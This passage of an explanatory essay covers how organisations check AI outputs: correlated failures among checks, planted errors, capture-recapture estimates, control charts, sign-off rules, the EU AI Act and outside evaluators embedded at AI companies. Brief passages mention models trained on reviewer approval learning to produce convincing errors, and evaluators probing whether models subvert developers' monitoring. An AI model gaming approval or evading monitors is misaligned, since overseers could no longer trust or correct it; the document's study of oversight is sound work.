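escape rate = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

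The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. Here it is 2.4 percentage points, the difference between 6.4% and 4%. It is likely to be larger if the same model writes and reviews the code, because whatever leads the model to make a mistake may also make the mistake look right to it.

Two checks with different weaknesses can catch more flaws together than two checks that miss flaws independently. Suppose another check also misses 40% of flaws on average, but misses 70% in easy tasks and only 10% in hard ones. Then only 1.6% of changes are flawed and pass both checks. So the second check with the lowest average miss rate is not always the best one.

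In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues repeated this experiment with the 48 AI-written versions that had passed the screening. Five coding agents had written them in three programming languages. If the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. The program needed the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

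Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible set of three versions, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the 387 came from a single version that failed 10,469 times. Without that version, the average was about 173, so voting mainly protected against one very bad program. It could not correct a mistake that two of the three versions shared.

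A larger study found a similar result on simpler tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the share fell below 30%. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

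AI reviewers from different companies can still lack the same knowledge. In a small experiment, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that broke specialist rules and showed the code to four AI reviewers, five times each. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule every time. Another bug swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the swapped values as correct in all five runs, while Gemini noticed the error every time. Tests written from the official rules caught every bug, but Zietsman knew where the bugs were, so the comparison favoured the tests.

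Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in reviews of scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers raised overlapping points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Three AI reviews therefore provide less variety than three human ones. Ghanem cites research that found models' errors become more alike as models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

An organisation that can add only one check should usually choose a different kind, such as a test based on the user's requirements, rather than another AI reviewer. Combining checks will not help if they all rely on the same wrong specification.

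### When AI review saves reviewers' time

An AI reviewer that finds defects does not automatically reduce the human workload. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers did 72 reviews of small programs with planted flaws. Some started from nothing, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that identified every planted flaw. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but told the developers that an AI had produced it.

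Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone, but the additional issues were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted flaws, which independent developers rated as the most serious issues. GPT-4's review already included 42% of the planted flaws on average, so the developers who started from it found few more. They mostly stayed near the lines mentioned in the review, as the research on anchoring would predict.

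Neither kind of AI review saved time. A newer model than GPT-4, which is now old, would not necessarily change this result, because even the developers with the complete review took about as long as those who worked alone. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own, which protects the developer's independence but does not save time.

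Unhelpful comments from AI reviewers can add to the work. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that projects merged 45.2% of AI-written pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. In 60% of the abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, most of the comments mentioned no serious problem, according to a keyword count. This does not prove that poor comments caused the difference, since people may have ignored pull requests they did not want.

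To save time, an organisation has to drop some human reading, and it needs evidence that this is safe. The best example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk mammograms, the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

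The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers than those in the other group (338 compared with 262). The share of women who were called back but turned out not to have cancer was about the same in both groups (1.5% and 1.4%).

The results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 included the cancers that screening had missed. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group between that screening and the next. Screening had therefore detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18% with AI, just within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. Some of the additional cancers found might never have caused harm, so the gain in detection may overstate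 the benefit to patients.

Several conditions made this possible. Sweden already had every mammogram read twice, so it could drop one reading and still have a radiologist look at each one. The women at highest risk still got a second reading. Mammograms are also much more alike than most AI outputs, and the trial used a single AI system in one country's screening programme. Most importantly, missed cancers usually show up within a few years, and the researchers could count them in both groups.

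With two reviewers on every output, the team of six can cover 60 outputs a week in its 60 hours. If it needed only 1.15 reviews per output, the average number of readings per woman in MASAI's AI group, it could cover 104. But the team cannot assume that its AI sorts outputs as well as the trial's software sorted mammograms. It would first have to measure how many defects get through with one reviewer and with two.

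## Measuring what the review misses and correcting the source

The number of errors that reviewers catch does not show how many they miss, because a low count can mean either good outputs or poor inspection. Some teams still use the count to decide whether to inspect a document again, doing so if it is unusually high or low. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) warn in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that this works only if all the documents have roughly the same defect density.

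For a more reliable answer, an organisation needs a separate estimate of what reviewers miss. It can plant known errors, compare the findings of two reviewers, or ask an expert to recheck approved outputs.

### Planting known errors

Airports plant errors every day through threat image projection, in which an X-ray system adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. At the European airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), the system did this to 2.9% of bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the planted image. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

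Seeded errors in AI outputs work the same way. If reviewers find 28 of 40, their estimated detection probability is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. For 1,000 fully reviewed outputs with 20 defects, that interval implies about 4 to 9 missed defects. Narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 320 seeded errors.

The team of six could use 4 of its 120 weekly reviews for seeded outputs. Collecting 40 results would then take ten weeks and 20 hours of reviewer time, and would yield about seven results per person, far too few to compare reviewers. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million results from 728 screeners and found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison if the average hit rate was below 90%. Decisions with consequences for individuals required about 200 or more. At four seeds a week, the team would need almost three years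 to reach 100 per person, so it should use the results to judge the review process as a whole.

Seeds are useful only if reviewers' performance on them predicts how well they catch real errors. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also tended to catch more of the real items, but the detection rate was lower for real items than for planted images. A detection rate measured with seeds may therefore overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, though it can still show whether detection is rising or falling.

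Some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About a third had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Reviewers could likewise spot a planted sentence if its style differs from the rest of an AI report. They may also learn to recognise old seeds, so Ghanem recommends keeping the set confidential and rotating it.

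### Choosing seeds that resemble real errors

People who plant errors tend to insert something wrong, but many real errors are omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting important information. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

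The benchmark tested AI reviewers, and some of its models were already old by the end of 2026. But human reviewers also find omissions hard to spot, and the mix of seeded errors can greatly change the measured detection rate. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong statements and 20% of omissions. They will catch 74% of seeded errors if one in ten is an omission, but only 50% of real errors if half are omissions.

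The best errors to plant are probably real ones that an earlier review missed. Briand and colleagues used data from an experiment in which researchers took defects that NASA had discovered later in development and put them back into two specifications. Even this approach leaves out errors that nobody has ever found. Litvak likewise warns that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

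The queue should also contain some outputs that experts have confirmed as correct, or a reviewer could score 100% by rejecting everything. Litvak's benchmark did not measure false alarms. Some airport systems can measure them by showing complete, prepared images of bags that contain no threat.

Seeding needs a safeguard to stop planted errors from taking effect. If someone changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg to test a pharmacist, the wrong dose must not reach the ward even if the pharmacist misses it. The safest method is to plant the error in a copy that the system cannot release. The original then needs its own review, because a reviewer who finds the planted error may stop looking before finding a real one.

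Seeds also make errors more common. Among 120 outputs with a 2% defect rate, four seeds raise the expected number of defective outputs from 2.4 to 6.4. The higher error rate may help reviewers stay alert, which is one reason airports use seeds. But detection could fall again if seeding stops.

### Counting seeds that are not independent

The interval of 55% to 82% holds only if each seed is a separate test. If someone plants four errors in each of ten outputs, a reviewer who skims one output may miss all four. With a correlation of 0.5 between seeds in the same output, the 40 seeds provide only as much information as 16 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 46% to 87%. Planting one error in each of 40 outputs is better.

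*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how treating repeated runs as independent can change a conclusion. The study ran several AI code-review methods three times on each of eight files with planted defects. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If all 24 runs were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. But repeated runs on the same file usually gave the same result. When Kwon treated each file as one unit, that probability rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. More runs on the same eight files would not have solved the problem, and Kwon estimated that a reliable comparison would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the difference.

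### Comparing two reviewers' findings

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching and marking some, releasing them and later catching another group. If half of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992.

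Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a document and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 on both lists. B found half of A's errors. If B also found half of all errors, the total is 20. In general,

estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

Here the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain undetected.

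The estimate is rough because there are so few errors. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end, which gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or 19.4. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the same method to count markets, gives a variance formula that puts the upper end of the 95% interval at about 25. So between 0 and about 9 errors could remain.

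That interval does not allow for shared blind spots. Suppose the document also contains 10 omissions that neither reviewer can see. A still finds 12 errors and B finds 10, with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20. But the true total is 30, so 14 errors remain rather than the estimated 4.

The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder to find than others. If there are 10 easy errors that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones with a 20% chance, each reviewer finds 11 errors on average, and 8.5 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 14, although there are 20. Their lists overlap so much because both reviewers find most of the easy errors, which makes their search look more complete than it was.

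Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections of eight requirements documents by NASA professionals. The documents had a known number of defects, and the estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four reviewers, no version was accurate enough for practical use. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the estimates were too low and proposed correcting them with a factor based on past inspections.

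*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that the calculation can fail without warning. The study compared several incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the other logs 20% more likely to lose actions that one log could not record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before.

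Some mistakes raise the estimate instead. If A and B describe the same error differently and nobody matches the two entries, the counted overlap is too small. With 4 shared errors instead of 6, the example's estimate rises from 20 to 30. False alarms can have a similar effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

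Someone should therefore confirm and match the errors before doing the calculation, and the reviewers should not talk to each other until both have finished. Even then, an estimate of 4 remaining errors is a good reason to inspect the document again, but reviewers should not stop just because the estimate is zero.

### Rechecking approved outputs

An expert can also reread a random sample of the outputs that reviewers approved. This measures real errors, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. Like any independent second reviewer, the expert should not see the first verdict, and needs more time than the first reviewer had or a different method from the one they used. Mixing in some rejected outputs helps hide the first verdict and also shows how many rejections were false alarms.

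Suppose reviewers read 1,000 outputs, reject 16 defective ones and approve the other 984. An expert rereads 200 of the approved outputs and finds 4 with defects. That suggests about 20 defects among all 984, so the reviewers caught 16 of about 36, or 44%. With so few defects in the sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The expert will miss some defects too, and if they catch only 80%, the best estimate falls to 39%.

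Rereading 200 outputs at 30 minutes each takes 100 hours, and experts may need longer. But the organisation also learns which defects have taken effect and can correct them. It can also count errors that come to light later without a recheck, such as cancers diagnosed between screenings.

Seeds and rechecks are most informative together. Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors from another source. If reviewers miss 30% of seeds but 56% of the AI's own errors, the ratio is about 1.9. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the reviewers share the AI's blind spots, although the seeds may also have been too easy to spot.

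Ghanem also recommends tracking several indicators between these tests. One is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, compared with the AI's known error rate. If the AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 outputs and reviewers override only one, they caught at most 5% of its errors. If they override 20, that doesn't show they caught the errors, because all 20 overridden outputs might have been correct.

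Other indicators concern the conditions for a good review. They include how many seeded errors reviewers catch without AI help, how long a review takes compared with the time available, and how often reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's. Like the signs of shallow review, these are only indirect evidence.

### Testing whether review helps

Reviewers can also make outputs worse. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer repairs 60% of its errors but spoils 8% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer repairs 60 and spoils 72. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8%, a loss of 1.2 percentage points. If p is the AI's error rate, r the share of errors repaired and s the share of correct outputs spoiled, then

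change in accuracy = p × r − (1 − p) × s

The same reviewer does more harm as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate is 10%, a reviewer who repairs 60% of errors can spoil up to 6.7% of correct outputs before the review lowers overall accuracy. If the AI's error rate is 2%, the limit is 1.2%.

However, accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. If each of the 60 repaired errors would have cost $5,000 and each of the 72 spoiled outputs costs $50, the review is well worth having. The organisation can also reduce the number of spoiled outputs by having someone confirm each change before it takes effect.

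Testing the net effect takes fairly little work if the organisation keeps both the AI's original and the reviewer's final version. An expert compares the two without knowing which is which. The expert needs to compare only the outputs that the reviewer changed, because the two versions of the others are identical. In the example, the expert would find 60 improvements and 72 deteriorations. The comparison shows whether review helps but not how many errors remain, so the organisation still needs to recheck approved outputs.

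Earlier experiments give a reason to run this test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The studies predate current AI systems and covered many kinds of collaboration besides checking finished outputs, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest.

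AI is now more accurate than its human partner in more tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On common emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate as physicians.

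Specialists, who would normally handle such complex cases, did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the cases were simulated and the study did not establish effects on patients, though Microsoft plans a hospital study. The study also compared physicians with the AI, not the AI with and without a physician's review. A physician who would solve few of these cases alone might still recognise some wrong diagnoses. But if that physician made 10% of the AI's correct diagnoses wrong, they would have to correct 49% of its wrong ones to keep accuracy at 83%.

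### Telling a real change from chance

Defect counts vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the control chart in the 1920s to help manufacturers decide when a variation deserved investigation. The chart plots each result against limits that a stable process would rarely cross. For an average defect rate p and n outputs per week, the usual limits are

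p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose the team of six reads 120 outputs a week and finds defects in 4% of them on average, or about 5 outputs. The upper limit is 9.4%, so 12 or more defective outputs in one week would be a signal, because a stable process would produce such a week only about once in six years. A week with 8 is within the normal range, and a manager who rewrites the AI's instructions after every such week is reacting to chance and may introduce new faults.

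The chart is slow to detect smaller changes. If the rate doubled to 8%, each week's rate would have only about a one-in-four chance of crossing the upper limit. The lower limit in this example is below zero, so no single week can signal a fall. Teams therefore also look for runs, such as eight weeks in a row below the average.

To interpret a fall in defects found, the team also needs to track the share of seeds that reviewers catch. If that share stays at 70%, the AI has probably improved. If it falls too, reviewers are probably missing more real defects. With only four seeds a week, the team would have to combine several months of results before drawing either conclusion.

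### Correcting the source

When the chart or a recheck reveals a problem, someone has to find its cause through root-cause analysis. In the hospital example, the AI agent's dosing program treated pounds as kilograms. Correcting that line of code protects patients whose doses are calculated with this program, but the agent may make the same mistake in the next program it writes. Perhaps the agent never received the manual for the older ward system. The hospital could then supply the manual for every such task, require a unit for every weight and add a test with a weight in pounds. It should also find out why the original tests and review did not catch the error.

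This kind of analysis depends on good records. Torres-Rivera (2026), in *From Principles To Practice*, argues that drug companies should treat their AI prompts as controlled documents, keeping every version, recording the model and settings behind each output, and formally approving important changes. Reviewers would record why they overrode an output. Torres-Rivera heads a consulting firm that specialises in this kind of compliance work, but the practical case is sound, because without the prompt, model version and source documents, an investigator often cannot tell whether an error came from a bad instruction, an outdated file or a model update.

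Deming thought manufacturers should put most of their effort into correcting the source of defects. In the third of his fourteen points for management, he told companies to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". An inspector finds a defect only after the factory has paid to make the faulty item, and some defects will always get through. If the process keeps producing the same fault, the factory pays to find and repair it every time.

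The formula for escapes supports Deming. For 1,000 outputs with a 2% defect rate and a detection probability of 0.8, halving the defect rate cuts escapes from 4 to 2. Raising detection to 0.9 has the same effect, but it usually takes more reviewer time and leaves 18 defects to repair instead of 8. The comparison assumes that reviewers stay equally alert as errors become rarer, which is a reason to keep planting known errors after the AI improves.

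Deming accepted some inspection, as his all-or-none rule shows. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, goes further, arguing that better-designed models will make much of today's inspection obsolete. The post promotes a product meant to stabilise models from the inside but offers no test results for it. A reader replied that high-stakes industries combine good design with monitoring and later checks. That seems safer for AI, because even developers cannot fully trace why a model produced a particular error.

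Correcting the source of an AI system's errors can therefore mean changing several things around the model:

- The organisation can clarify the instructions, replace outdated documents or give the system a calculator instead of relying on its arithmetic.
- It can add an automatic test for each kind of error that has escaped.
- It can switch to another model, or stop using AI for the tasks on which errors persist.

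A developer can also retrain the model, although training it on reviewers' approval may teach it to produce convincing errors.

An organisation can repeat old work under new conditions more cheaply with AI than in a factory. Before adopting a new prompt, it can compare the old and new versions on several hundred past tasks. The tasks should include some that the system used to get right, since correcting one error can cause another. They should also include some that nobody used when writing the new prompt, or the test will show only that the prompt works on familiar cases.

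A one-off output, such as a reactor safety report, may have no comparable past tasks to repeat and no series of results to chart. The organisation can still correct the instructions and sources, but it has little evidence of how well the corrections worked, so the finished report needs a full inspection.

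## Assigning sign-off, outside audit and legal responsibility

No matter how many people and programs have checked a reactor safety report, someone has to decide that it is fit to use and sign it. Engineers have long had rules about who may sign, who must check, and how independent the checker should be of the people who did the work.

### Rules for signing and checking

In the United States, many building designs need the seal of a licensed professional engineer. Getting a licence usually requires an accredited degree, about four years of experience and two exams. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers from signing documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents not prepared under their direction and control.

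The second rule requires more than most reviews of AI outputs involve. An engineer who looks over a finished AI design and seals it has not directed the work. To seal it properly, the engineer would at least have to set the requirements, check the calculations and have the power to change the result.

An engineer's seal shows who is responsible, but it doesn't guarantee a check. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The fabricator replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so the upper walkway carried the lower one. This doubled the load on the upper connections. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without recalculating those connections. Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the structural drawings and of the project engineer under him. A state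 appeals court agreed that an engineer cannot pass on the responsibility that comes with the seal.

US regulations require airlines to list the maintenance tasks that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and anyone who works on such a task may not inspect it. Each airline must also keep a list of authorised inspectors by name. Managers outside the inspection unit may not overrule an inspector unless they are in charge of both inspection and maintenance.

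GitHub follows the same principle by not letting a developer who gives Copilot a task supply the required approval. But a software project can adopt that rule and still let a product manager overrule the reviewer on launch day.

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, covers the checker's whole organisation. It distinguishes three forms of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the product and form their own understanding of the problem.
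- Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without the developers' permission.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control their budget.

Ghanem explains that the standard uses the term "independent verification and validation" only for organisations with all three. Ghanem adds that two such organisations can still miss the same faults if both rely on the same AI model. Organisational separation alone therefore can't show that two checks are independent.

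### How delegated checking failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf. These employees may have excellent technical knowledge, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. The software could push the aircraft's nose down by moving its tail surface. Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still used the lower figure. The software also relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

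A Boeing engineer had raised the weakness in 2015, asking whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. The committee also described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more staff. Congress kept delegation, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the work and made it an offence for the manufacturer to interfere with them.

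A company that lets its own staff approve its AI system's outputs can protect their independence, for example by having them report to someone who has no launch date to meet. It should also cancel earlier approvals when the system gains new powers, such as permission to make larger payments.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

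- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Under the EU AI Act, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it when certain systems identify people remotely by face or other biometric data. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher figure is the limit for large companies.

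These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A hospital whose scan-reading software counts as a high-risk medical device therefore has until August 2028. Most coding assistants are not high-risk systems.

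Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. It requires awareness of automation bias, but the trial with 44 AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. A provider could supply a warning, a training course and a stop button, and the overseers might still miss most errors.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that most depended on people doing things that research suggests they cannot do reliably, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Green thinks the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems. An official who would hesitate to let software decide on welfare payments may agree once a caseworker has to approve each decision, even if the caseworker rarely changes one.

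Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review the case. For AI outputs, the evidence could come from planted errors or from experts who recheck approved work.

This argument is strongest where reviewers see only a score and have little time. Reviewers who can open the sources and run tests have a better chance of catching errors, but Green's proposal would still require testing whether they do.

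The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in automated systems, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and its makers.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber, partly for doing too little to counter the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver could have braked and so deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly and had removed the second person who used to share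 it.

The same thing can happen to people who review AI outputs. Naito argues that if reviewers stay accountable while persistently receiving more outputs than they can review, review becomes nominal and their signatures record who will take the blame.

Still, there are good reasons to name a reviewer. When six people can each approve an output, each may assume that another has read it properly. A named reviewer has a reason to read it carefully and, if the organisation allows it, grounds to refuse approval. The developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues also wanted a named reviewer for AI-written code.

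The crumple-zone problem arises when a person answers for something they cannot control, so an organisation can hold each person responsible only for what they do control. In the team of six, each reviewer would answer for how they used the 30 minutes they had for each output. A named manager would answer for sending 150 outputs to reviewers who had time for 120, and the person who chose the AI system would answer for its defect rate.

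### Invented citations as a test of liability

Legal filings already have a named signatory who can be penalised. Under US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supportable. Invented cases are also among the easiest AI errors to catch, because the lawyer only has to look them up.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, six of which did not exist. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer gave colleagues an outline written with AI, and they worked it into a brief without checking. About 9 of the 27 citations were wrong. A special master, appointed by the court to manage part of the case, ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise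 the individual lawyers. Several qualified people had handled the brief, and each apparently relied on someone else to check the citations.

Such cases continued after the early penalties made headlines. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of these cases, had catalogued at least 490 court filings containing material invented by AI in six months. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers and disqualified three lawyers from their case.

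The count shows that liability does not guarantee even a simple check, but it doesn't measure how much checking liability produces. If the number of AI-assisted filings quadruples and the share with invented cases falls by half, the number of incidents still doubles. The database also includes many people who represented themselves and had no licence to lose, and it omits invented cases that nobody noticed.

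Small fines may also be too weak to change behaviour. Suppose that checking a brief costs $300 of a lawyer's time, 5% of AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case, and courts notice half of these. If the fine is $5,000, a lawyer who never checks pays an average of $125 per brief, which is less than the cost of checking. If getting caught also costs $50,000 in lost business, the average rises to $1,375 and checking is worthwhile. But lawyers who think invented cases are much less common than this may still skip the check.

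### Auditing the review instead of the output

A reviewer decides whether a particular dosing program is safe, while an auditor examines whether the hospital's reviews would have caught the error if the program were unsafe. The auditor can find the reviews inadequate even when the program is safe, because an organisation with poor reviews can still have sound outputs for a while.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reported this combination twice at Anthropic. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and found the evidence in the report inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no".

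The second case concerned the August report's section on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes METR's review. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were too limited to do catastrophic harm rather than because the safeguards worked. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have revealed a high risk, and recommended attacking the company's monitoring system from end to end to see what it misses.

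An auditor has to see the company at work to reach such conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. Testing the finished model would not reveal gaps in that coverage.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

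In October and November 2026, two AI companies announced that outside evaluators would work on their premises. Most of these evaluators study models and safeguards, but an auditor of human review would likewise need to negotiate what they may see, examine and publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR comparable to that of an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a defined task. The terms differ considerably:

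| Evaluator | Access and scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of the company's own risk team, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
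| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI. A board committee gets the unredacted report |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, within which METR sets its own priorities | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
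| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz also quotes a restriction on Apollo's team, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A similar restriction would seriously limit an auditor of human review, because reviewers' own accounts are often the best evidence that they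 have too little time.

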